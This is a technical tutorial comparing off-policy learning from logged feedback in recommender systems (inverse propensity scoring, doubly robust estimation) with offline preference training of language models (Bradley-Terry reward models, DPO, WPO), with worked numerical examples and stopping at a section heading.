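# Learning from Logged Feedback: What Recommender Systems and Offline Preference Training of Language Models Have in Common

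## The shared problem: feedback only on what was shown

A recommender system chooses which items, such as films, songs, clothes or news articles, to show each user of a website or app. Most large recommender systems learn from a log of what earlier versions showed and what users then clicked, played or bought. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, writes text in reply to a prompt. After its general training, developers usually tune it on human judgments of its replies. Sometimes they gather new judgments as the model changes, but often they train it on a fixed collection, which is called offline preference training.

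The two jobs come from different research communities but share a statistical difficulty. An engineer wants to build a better system using data that contain feedback only on an older system's outputs. Nobody knows whether the user who ignored a jacket would have clicked on the boots, or what an annotator would have thought of an answer that no model wrote. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Batch Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback through Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, call such a log biased and incomplete because it over-represents whatever the old system favoured and lacks feedback on everything else. A guess that differs from the logged output therefore has no score, whereas in ordinary supervised learning each training example comes with the right answer, so a program can score any guess against it.

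### The contextual bandit

The standard model of this situation is the contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"): a gambler who pulls one arm finds out nothing about what the others would have paid. In each round a context $x$ arrives. A policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to each possible output, draws one output $y$. A reward then arrives for that output and for no other. Rounds do not influence one another, which makes the contextual bandit simpler than full reinforcement learning, where each action changes the situation that the next one meets. Writing $r(x,y)$ for the expected reward of an output, the value of a policy is its average reward over contexts and over its own draws:

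$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treats the choice of stories on Yahoo's front page as a problem of this form. The context describes the visitor and the available articles, the output is one article, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so a policy's value is its click-through rate.

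Language models fit the same description. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt as the context, a complete response as a single output, and the language model as the policy. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (Gupta, 2025) also compares the rewards, which are clicks or purchases for a recommender and usually the score from a learned model of human feedback for a language model. These rewards differ slightly in kind, because a click is an observation while a learned model's score is a prediction.

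### One row from each field

ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer, has released a log with everything the theory asks for. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, describe it: for seven days in November 2019 the site chose items either uniformly at random or with an adaptive bandit algorithm, and filled three positions on the page. In the largest campaign, with 80 items, users clicked on 0.35% of the random recommendations and 0.50% of the adaptive ones. Each row holds features of the user, the item and its position, whether a click followed, and the probability with which the system displayed that item there. Leaving the position aside, a row is

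$$(x_i,\;y_i,\;r_i,\;p_i).$$

A preference row looks different. One example in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) starts from a prompt asking for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other talks about mayonnaise and remarks that people use it as a weapon. The annotator marked the mayonnaise answer as the more helpful. (Human feedback is like this sometimes.) The usual notation is $(x, y_w, y_l)$, with $w$ for the winner and $l$ for the loser. To bring it closer to the recommender row, keep the two responses in the order in which the annotator saw them and record the verdict separately:

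$$(x_i,\;y_i^{(1)},\;y_i^{(2)},\;z_i),\qquad z_i=1\text{ if the annotator preferred }y_i^{(1)},\text{ else }0.$$

So there are two outputs where the shop's log has one, a verdict in place of a reward, and no column for $p$.

That missing column is the *propensity* $p_i=\mu(y_i\mid x_i)$, the probability with which the *logging policy* $\mu$ chose the logged output. The logging policy, which many papers call the behaviour policy, is whatever produced the outputs in the data. The *target policy* $\pi$ is the new one being trained or evaluated. The ratio $w=\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ is the *importance weight* of a logged output, and it is large when the target policy is much more likely to choose that output than the logging policy was.

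Preference training adds a *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a fixed model, and penalizes the trained model for moving away from it. In the textbook setting, the reference model also wrote both responses, so $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}=\mu$. Real datasets often don't match this setting. In the Portuguese dataset behind *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred responses to harmless prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones, so no single $\mu$ describes how both were generated.

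### Estimating a new policy's value from an old log

Averaging the logged rewards gives the value of the logging policy, not of the target policy. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS, also inverse propensity weighting) repairs this by multiplying each reward by its importance weight:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}\,r_i$$

The reason it works takes one line. For a given context, the logging policy draws output $y$ with probability $\mu(y\mid x)$, so the expected contribution of a row is

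$$\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

The propensities cancel, and averaging over contexts gives $V(\pi)$. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over possible logs is $V(\pi)$. Setting every reward to 1 in the same calculation shows that the importance weights average to 1.

An invented shop has three items and, for simplicity, identical users. The logging policy shows the jacket with probability 0.5, the boots with 0.3 and the scarf with 0.2. The target policy would show them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, respectively.

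| Item shown | Click | Propensity | Target probability | Weight | Weight × click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jacket | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| boots | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| scarf | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The plain average of the clicks is 0.33, and the IPS estimate is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. If the single click had been on the scarf instead of the jacket, the plain average would be the same, but the IPS estimate would be 2.5/3, or about 0.83. *Taming the Monster* (2014) describes IPS as filling in a full set of rewards for each row, where the shown item gets its reward divided by its propensity and every other item gets zero. A click on the scarf counts as 1/0.2 = 5 clicks, to make up for the four times in five when the shop showed something else, and the target policy is credited with half of that, or 2.5 clicks.

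Suppose the true click rates are 20% for the jacket, 10% for the boots and 30% for the scarf. The target policy's value is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.22. The expected contribution of one IPS row is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.3, which is also 0.22. So both 0.13 and 0.83 are draws from a distribution whose mean is the true value, but with only three rows, an estimate can be far from that mean. The error can be much larger. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) gives a case in which a propensity of 0.01 leads to an estimated click-through rate of 10,000%.

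IPS is unbiased only if the recorded propensities are correct and the logging policy gives some probability to every output that the target policy might choose. If the shop had never shown the scarf, the scarf's 0.15 would drop out of the sum and IPS would average 0.07, however long the log. The reward must also depend only on the output shown in that row. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, find this assumption reasonable for a homepage with one slot but doubtful for feeds with several.

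A simulation by Douglas and colleagues shows how much the logging policy matters. The catalogue had 10,000 items, and the target policy picked among the ten best. When the logging policy drew from the ten items that looked best on noisy estimates, 1,000 rows gave an IPS estimate as accurate as 100,000 rows from a policy that drew uniformly from the whole catalogue.

*Learning* a policy by maximizing the IPS estimate also favours policies whose estimates are high by luck. To counter this, counterfactual risk minimization (CRM) penalizes the estimate's variance. Another problem is propensity overfitting, in which the estimate rises just because the policy gives logged outputs more or less probability, whatever their rewards.

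### From comparisons to a reward

A preference row has no numerical reward $r$ to multiply. Developers still collect comparisons because people find them easier to give than scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that labelers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, so the researchers asked them to pick the best of four texts instead. These choices were also noisy, since on two of the tasks the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

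The usual bridge from comparisons to rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden reward and that the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ depends on the difference:

$$P(a\succ b\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. A *reward model* $\hat r$ is a network, often a copy of the language model, that outputs a single number. A developer fits it to the comparisons by minimizing $-\log\sigma(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l))$, which is logistic regression on reward differences. The loss for a row is 0.31 if the network scores the winner 1 higher than the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the loser 1 higher.

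The predicted preferences depend only on differences between rewards, so rewards of 2 and 1 fit the data exactly as well as rewards of 102 and 101. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that adding to the rewards any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the penalized objective below.

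The Bradley-Terry model is convenient but contested. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, object that it assumes preferences are transitive and independent of context, which human preferences often are not. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, are less concerned, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. That defence seems good enough for picking the best of several candidates. It is weaker when the reward is traded off against a penalty, because the size of the gaps between rewards then matters too.

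And that trade is the standard procedure. Having fitted $\hat r$, the developer looks for the policy that maximizes

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The second term is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the two policies, and $\beta$ sets its weight. If training raises a response's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, its log-ratio is $\log 4\approx1.39$, and at $\beta=0.1$ the penalty subtracts about 0.14 from the reward each time that response is drawn. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep the policy near the texts on which the reward model was valid. In their style tasks, it was also meant to keep the writing coherent and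 on topic, since they had asked labelers to judge only style. Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model.

$J_\beta$ has no importance weight. The policy generates new responses and the reward model scores them, including responses very different from any that annotators compared. Recommender researchers call this the *direct method*, which predicts the reward of every output and then averages the predictions under the new policy. The method is only as accurate as its predictor, which is least reliable for outputs with no logged feedback.

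IPS does carry over to pairs, though, and exactly. Xu and colleagues prove that when both responses come independently from a known policy,

$$P(\pi\succ\mu)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(y^{(1)})\,z+w(y^{(2)})\,(1-z)\big],$$

where the left side is the probability that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\mu$. (They write $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for $\mu$, since in their setting the two coincide.) In each row $z$ keeps the winner's weight and discards the loser's, so the recipe is to average half the weight of the preferred response. Three pairs whose winners have weights 1.6, 0.5 and 1.2 give (0.8 + 0.25 + 0.6)/3 = 0.55, an estimated win rate of 55%. The formula needs no Bradley–Terry model. But it estimates a win rate against one particular opponent, which is not the same thing as an average reward.

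### Matching the terms

| Role | Recommender | Preference training | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|---|
| context $x$ | user and circumstances | prompt | exact |
| output $y$ | item | whole response | exact in form; very different in size |
| policy $\pi$ | rule for choosing items | language model | exact |
| propensity $\mu(y\mid x)$ | recorded or estimated display probability | probability under the model that wrote the response | exact, but absent from the usual preference row |
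| reference probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ | at most, the current system's probability | the fixed model's probability | loose: a propensity only if the reference model wrote the responses |
| feedback | click | comparison | loose: absolute against relative |
| predicted reward | click model | reward model | loose: a reward model has no natural zero |

Xu and colleagues rightly call the propensity model of causal statistics "similar to the reference policy", but the two have different roles. A propensity describes how the data were generated, so a wrong one biases the estimate. The developer chooses a reference policy to keep the new model close to it, and may have good reasons to choose a different one. The ratios $\pi/\mu$ and $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are easy to confuse because they look alike.

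### Differences in size, feedback and access

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube recommender that chooses among many millions of items. The number of possible texts is far larger. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the model wrote only 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows more than $10^{112}$ continuations. Preferred responses in the *Tucano 2 Cool* data average about 500 tokens, and those in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) are mostly between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens long.

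A language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the response's importance weight is the product of the per-token probability ratios between the target policy and the logging policy. If the target policy makes each token of a 500-token response just 1% more probable than the logging policy did, the weight is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. A recommender that shows one item has only one ratio, but one that optimizes whole listening sessions has a product of many. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026) addresses this in a music recommender by limiting the number of ratios in each weight.

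Clicks and comparisons also carry different information. A click rate of 0.5% is meaningful on its own, and an engineer can compare it with the rate for another user or another month. A comparison ranks two responses to the same prompt but does not show whether both were excellent or both useless. Finer scales do not solve this problem. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) asked annotators whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, which measures the difference in quality but not how good either response is. Clicks are ambiguous in another way, because a user who does not click on an item does not necessarily dislike it.

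Probabilities are easier to obtain for language models than for recommender systems. Anyone with a model's weights can compute the probability it assigns to any text, including text that another model wrote, and can sample as many new responses as they like. Chen and colleagues could not log propensities at YouTube because the recommendations came from several systems, many of them outside the team's control and some of them deterministic. Instead, they estimated the propensities by adding an output layer to the network that computes the new policy and training that layer to predict which item the older systems had chosen. They also had to approximate their own policy's probabilities during training, since the exact calculation runs over every item in the catalogue.

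"Exactly" needs a small caveat for language models as well. Developers often sample with fast serving software and train with other code, and the two can disagree about probabilities. *Advantage Matching* (2026) reports average importance weights between its trained model and the served copy that deviate from 1, and reads this as a mismatch between the two policies. (A finite sample that happens to miss a few rare, enormous weights could also produce an average away from 1.)

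Chen and colleagues point out that observing a reward requires making a real recommendation to a real user, and they considered realistic simulation out of reach. A language-model developer can have a reward model score a million new responses overnight, but still has to ask people what they think of them. The two fields are becoming more alike in this respect. The music recommender in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* includes a network that predicts how a listener will react to a proposed track. This network is close to a reward model and is limited in the same way, since its training log contains no reactions to tracks that nobody heard.

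## Establishing which policy produced the data

Every importance weight has a propensity in its denominator, so the first step is to find out how the old system chose the outputs in the log. A recommender team may have recorded the propensities, may have to estimate them afterwards, or may discover that the old system made no random choices. People who download a file of preference pairs often don't know which models wrote the responses.

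### Recorded and estimated propensities

In large logs, estimated propensities usually work better than recorded ones, as Narita, Yasui and Yata (2019) prove in *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback*. Suppose the invented shop wants to know the scarf's click rate and has 100 rows. It showed the scarf with probability 0.2, but by chance the log contains 30 scarf rows instead of 20, and 9 of them have clicks. Dividing by the recorded propensity gives 9/(100 × 0.2), or 45%. The estimated propensity is the scarf's actual share of the log, 0.3, and dividing by that gives 9/(100 × 0.3), or 30%, which is the click rate among the scarf rows. Using the estimated propensity corrects for the 10 extra scarf rows that inflated the first result.

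The theorem holds when every action has some chance of being chosen in every context and the estimate converges quickly enough. Under those conditions, no other asymptotically normal estimator has a smaller variance in large samples.

Narita and colleagues tried this on 57,619 rows from CyberAgent, a Japanese advertising company whose algorithm picks one of four visual designs for each advertisement. They estimated the click rate of a policy that always shows the design with the best predicted rate. With the true propensities, the 95% confidence interval was ±0.171 (the company multiplied all rates by a secret constant). Propensities from a logistic regression cut that to ±0.113, and those from a random forest only to ±0.159. The random forest helped less because it resists overfitting, and a little overfitting is useful here, since the aim is to match the choices that the log happens to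 contain. The new policy's estimated click rate was 10–15% higher than the old one's. The claim that this gain is statistically significant treats the old policy's click rate as exactly known, so it is weaker than it sounds.

Estimation can also go badly wrong if the recorded context leaves out anything that influenced both the old system's choice and the user's response. Suppose the shop always shows the scarf on cold days and the boots on warm days, half of all days are cold, and the log doesn't record the weather. The estimated propensity of the scarf is then 0.5. If users click on the scarf 50% of the time on cold days and 10% on warm days, IPS estimates the value of always showing the scarf at 50% instead of the true 30%, and a larger log doesn't correct the error.

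### Deterministic logging

The shop's policy in the weather example is deterministic, but it looks random because the log omits the weather. If the log included it, the scarf's propensity would be 1 on cold days and 0 on warm days, and no weighting could recover what would have happened if the shop had shown scarves on warm days.

Narita and colleagues allow some determinism. CyberAgent's algorithm draws a random predicted click rate for each design and shows the design with the highest draw, so its choice is fixed once it has made the draws. This is acceptable because each design had a chance of being shown before the draws. A system that always shows the same item in the same context gives the other items no chance.

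An engineer can still fit a propensity model to a deterministic log, and a simple model will output fractions such as 0.7. But these fractions describe how well the model can guess the old rule, not how often the system would have chosen differently. The comparison then rests on the assumption that similar users who saw different items would have reacted alike, which is the assumption behind the direct method too. (Researchers in machine translation, where systems usually output their single best translation, have trained on deterministic logs anyway.)

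### Who wrote the preference pairs

Language models normally sample their outputs, so preference data rarely lack randomness. The usual problem is that the responses were written by a model other than $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which writes them in the textbook setting. For example, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, trained on the 63,000 pairs in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset, which came from models such as GPT-4 and Llama-2 and not from the model being trained.

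Even when the reference model wrote the responses, its probabilities may not be the propensities. To build data for a research agent, *OffSeeker* (2026) samples several attempts at each task from the reference model, scores them, pairs the two best with the two worst, and leaves out the rest. A response's chance of being in the data therefore depends on its score as well as on $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the final dataset alone is not enough to calculate it.

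Sampling settings also affect which policy produced the data. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues sampled responses from their own model at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If the model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the second comes up about 12% of the time at this temperature. They also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, so some responses could never appear even though the model gives them a positive probability.

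### What the ratio to the reference measures

None of this stops people from running DPO, whose formula contains no $\mu$. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective $J_\beta$ has the closed form $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

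DPO puts this expression in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry model. $Z(x)$ cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt, and the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x,y_w)-\hat r_\pi(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \hat r_\pi=\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

The quantity $\hat r_\pi$ is an *implicit reward*, the model's current estimate of how good a response is, up to a constant for each prompt.

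The importance weight $\pi/\mu$ divides by the probability under the policy that produced the data, so it can differ enormously from $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Suppose GPT-4 wrote a response to which it gave a probability of $10^{-60}$, while the reference model gives it $10^{-90}$ and the trained model $10^{-89}$. Then $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is 10, so training has made the response more likely, but the importance weight is $10^{-29}$. Using 10 in the IPS formula would count the response ten times, although the trained model would almost never write it.

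With enough data and a flexible enough model, DPO can recover the right rewards regardless of which policy produced the responses. Suppose annotators compare responses $a$ and $b$ many times. The best-fitting gap between their implicit rewards is the log-odds that annotators prefer $a$. If the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, those log-odds equal $r(a)-r(b)$, however often the pair appears in the data.

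The argument fails when the source of a response decides its label, as with the larger and smaller models in part of the *Tucano 2 Cool* data. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out what DPO learns if preferred responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

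The implicit reward is now $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, up to a constant. It measures how typical a response is of the preferred pile compared with the rejected pile. If a response makes up 30% of the preferred pile and 10% of the rejected pile, training at $\beta=1$ multiplies its reference probability by 3 before normalization. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, even if the response reflects a habit of the larger model that no reader cares about.

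*P²-DPO* (2026) makes the stronger claim that DPO cannot learn from responses the reference model would never write, because the implicit reward of those responses goes to infinity and the gradient vanishes. This seems wrong for ordinary language models, which give every text some positive probability. The trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so the ratio of their probabilities starts at 1 for every response, however improbable, and the factor that scales the gradient starts at half its maximum.

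### Loss, normalizing policy and sampling policy

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, separate three choices that DPO bundles together. They study methods that minimize

$$\ell\!\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\nu(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\nu(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\ell$ is any suitable loss function and $\nu$ is a *normalizing policy*. (They write $\mu$ for it, although it need not have produced any data.) DPO uses the logistic loss with $\nu=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and a method called IPO uses a squared loss with the same $\nu$. Several others drop $\nu$, which amounts to making it uniform.

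Their theorem compares the trained policy with a benchmark $\pi^*$, which has to fit the preferences on every pair at once and belong to the class of policies that training can reach. They also assume that log-probabilities are bounded, that the loss has some curvature $c$ around the optimum, and that the data cover $\pi^*$. Coverage means that errors in log-probability are at most $C$ times larger on the benchmark's own responses than on the logged ones. For this it is enough that no response has an importance weight $\pi^*/\mu$ above $C$. If the trained policy's expected loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, then

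$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{c}}+\frac{e^{R}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{c},$$

where $R$ bounds the difference between the two log-ratios.

The normalizing policy $\nu$ doesn't appear in the bound, but it determines the benchmark. With Bradley–Terry preferences, the logistic loss and $\nu=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the benchmark is the usual KL-penalized optimum. With a uniform $\nu$, the benchmark depends on the reward alone. The sampling policy $\mu$ doesn't change the benchmark, but it affects the bound through $C$. This requirement is much weaker than that of IPS, because $\mu$ doesn't have to be known. However, $C$ can be huge for long texts, and it can't be measured without knowing $\mu$.

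Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, using either the logistic or the squared loss and setting $\nu$ to either the reference model or uniform. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the summaries. Both logistic versions peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while both squared versions stayed stable. By the end, the average difference between the log-ratios was about 73 for the logistic loss and under 5 for the squared loss, and the measured curvatures were about 0.0007 and 2, respectively. With $R$ at 73, the last term of the bound contains $e^{73}$, so the bound guarantees nothing. Normalizing by the reference model gave a small, consistent improvement with the squared loss. The experiments did not vary the sampling policy, so they did not test the part of the theory that matters most for data of unknown origin.

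### Doubly robust estimation

IPS needs the right propensities and the direct method needs the right reward predictions. The *doubly robust* estimator combines them and needs only one of the two to be right. In its recommender form it is

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\sum_y\pi(y\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,y)+\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\mu(y_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)\right].$$

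The first part is the direct method. The second takes the prediction error on each logged row and weights it as IPS would.

In the invented shop, the target policy's true value was 0.22. Suppose a click model is right about the jacket and the boots but predicts 10% for the scarf, whose true rate is 30%. The direct method gives 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.12. Scarf rows make up a fifth of the log and have a weight of 2.5, and the model's predictions for them are too low by 0.2 on average. The correction therefore adds 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, which brings the estimate to 0.22. If instead the click model is right and the propensities are wrong, the prediction errors average zero, so the correction does too. The estimate is biased only when both are wrong. If the scarf's propensity is also mistakenly recorded as 0.4 instead of 0.2, its weight halves, the correction is 0.05 and the estimate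 is 0.17.

Xu and colleagues carry this over to pairs in a method they call doubly robust preference optimization. A preference model $\hat g(x,y,y')$ predicts the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, and each row contributes

$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y^{(a)})\big]+\frac12\big(\hat w(y^{(1)})-\hat w(y^{(2)})\big)\big(z-\hat g(x,y^{(1)},y^{(2)})\big).$$

The first part predicts how often new responses from the target policy would beat the logged ones. The second corrects this prediction using the annotator's verdict $z$. Suppose the weights are 1.6 and 0.4, and the preference model $\hat g$ gives the first response a 70% chance of winning. The correction is ½ × (1.6 − 0.4) × 0.3 = 0.18 if it wins and ½ × (1.6 − 0.4) × (−0.7) = −0.42 if it loses. If 70% is the true chance, these average to zero, whatever the weights. A correct preference model is therefore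 enough to make the estimate right on average. If the weights are correct instead, the second part cancels the preference model's error on average.

That second guarantee holds only if the two predictions $\hat g(x,y,y')$ and $\hat g(x,y',y)$ add up to 1 on average, a condition the recommender version doesn't have. A Bradley–Terry reward model meets it automatically, but a network that reads both responses and is biased towards the first may not. Setting $\hat g=0$ violates this condition and makes the estimate too low by one half, whereas setting $\hat r=0$ in the recommender formula gives plain IPS.

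To test the estimator, Xu and colleagues had a small language model write film reviews and a sentiment classifier choose the more positive of each pair. The true win rate of the target policy was 68.1%. They then replaced the preference model with random numbers, replaced the reference policy with the model from before fine-tuning, or did both. With both replaced, the estimator's error hardly fell after 800 pairs. The error was much smaller when only one was replaced, and close to zero at 1,500 pairs when neither was.

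They also trained policies to maximize the estimate minus a KL penalty. Their bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one includes the errors of the preference model and the reference policy only as a product, so errors of 0.1 and 0.2 contribute on the order of 0.02. The corresponding bound for DPO includes the reference error by itself. On Reddit summaries, where the available reference model came from a different dataset, the method clearly beat both DPO and PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. On a dialogue dataset, the version with a Bradley–Terry preference model beat PPO 57% of the time but only matched DPO. A version with a more general preference model did best.

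However, the training code clips large importance weights. This deliberately distorts them, so the result can be wrong even when the reference policy is correct.

*Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) describes another problem, which arises when recommenders use large networks. A network that can fit every logged reward exactly has no prediction errors left on the training rows. The correction is then zero everywhere, so doubly robust learning becomes the direct method. Cross-fitting avoids this by training the predictor on one part of the log and computing the corrections on another. The method of Xu and colleagues needs the same separation, or a preference model trained on other data.

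### Reweighting pairs from other models

A simpler method is to keep the DPO loss but give more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate. If we sampled pairs from that policy and kept only those in the dataset, each pair would appear with probability proportional to $\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)$. In weighted preference optimization (WPO), Zhou and colleagues therefore multiply each pair's loss by this product. Because the product is tiny for long texts, in practice they use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, adjusted for how confident the model is at each position.

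The training code treats each pair's weight as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes in its account of WPO, training could lower the loss by changing the weights. For instance, it could make both responses in a difficult pair improbable, so that the pair contributed almost nothing to the loss.

After a correction for answer length, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback had a win rate against GPT-4-turbo of 24.4% with WPO and 20.6% with DPO. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rates were 33.8% and 28.2%. Most of the benefit came from weighting pairs by the probability of the rejected response, which alone did about as well as the full method. Weighting by the probability of the preferred response alone was mostly worse than DPO. Pan and colleagues find that the quality of the preferred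 responses matters most. This is compatible with the WPO result, which concerns how likely the model is to write a response rather than how good the response is.

Despite the resemblance, WPO's weight is not an importance weight either. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the correct weight for a pair is

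$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)},$$

and that WPO's version is right only if the logging policy was uniform. Suppose the current policy finds two pairs equally likely, but the logging policy produced the first four times as often. WPO gives them equal weights, so the first still counts four times as much in total.

Ackermann and colleagues apply the full ratio to the reward model instead of the policy. They train a policy for a while, refit the reward model with weights that favour responses typical of the new policy, then resume training. On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, their method had a win rate of 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, 47.0% for WPO and 43.7% for DPO. The weights account for only part of the gain. To control the variance, the researchers raised each ratio to the power 0.001, which on its own turns even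 $10^{100}$ into about 1.26. They also moved the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy at each stage. In a separate comparison, that change alone raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

In the same experiments, WPO beat DPO in only three of the six combinations of model and task. The model being tuned had written the pairs, so there was less mismatch to correct than in UltraFeedback. Later work has kept looking for better weights. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) adds importance weights to DPO-type losses to imitate training on fresh samples without generating them.

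### Data of unknown origin

It is worth finding out which policy produced the data before choosing a method. If the data file records the model and its sampling settings, and the model's weights are public, anyone can compute the propensities afterwards. A company that logs its own users' ratings should be able to look up the propensities. An outsider generally can't compute them for a closed model such as GPT-4. If somebody selected the pairs by score, computing the propensities also requires the discarded candidates.

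When the source remains unknown, Xu and colleagues suggest estimating it by fine-tuning a language model on all the responses, both preferred and rejected. Recommender teams fit propensity models for the same purpose, but the advantage that Narita and colleagues proved may not carry over to language models. Their data covered four advertisements with thousands of views each, whereas a long response usually appears only once. Small errors in the token probabilities also multiply over the length of a response. An estimate this rough is safer in a doubly robust estimator with a good preference model than in plain IPS.

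The alternative is a method that doesn't use propensities. DPO or its squared-loss relative is adequate if annotators actually compared the responses and the data contain the kind of answer the new model should give. If one model supplied all the preferred responses, a developer should first check whether they were preferred for their quality or just their style. WPO's weights are easy to add and may help when the responses come from very different models, but using them amounts to assuming that the logging policy was uniform, and no real language model samples responses uniformly.

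Sampling new responses from the current model and recording the settings removes any doubt about which policy produced the data. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, plain DPO on a mixture of the Mistral model's own responses and GPT-4-turbo's reached 37.9%, compared with 24.4% for WPO on the old pairs. Part of that difference may be due to GPT-4-turbo, which wrote one candidate in six and did all the judging.

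## Choosing a penalty for leaving the logged data

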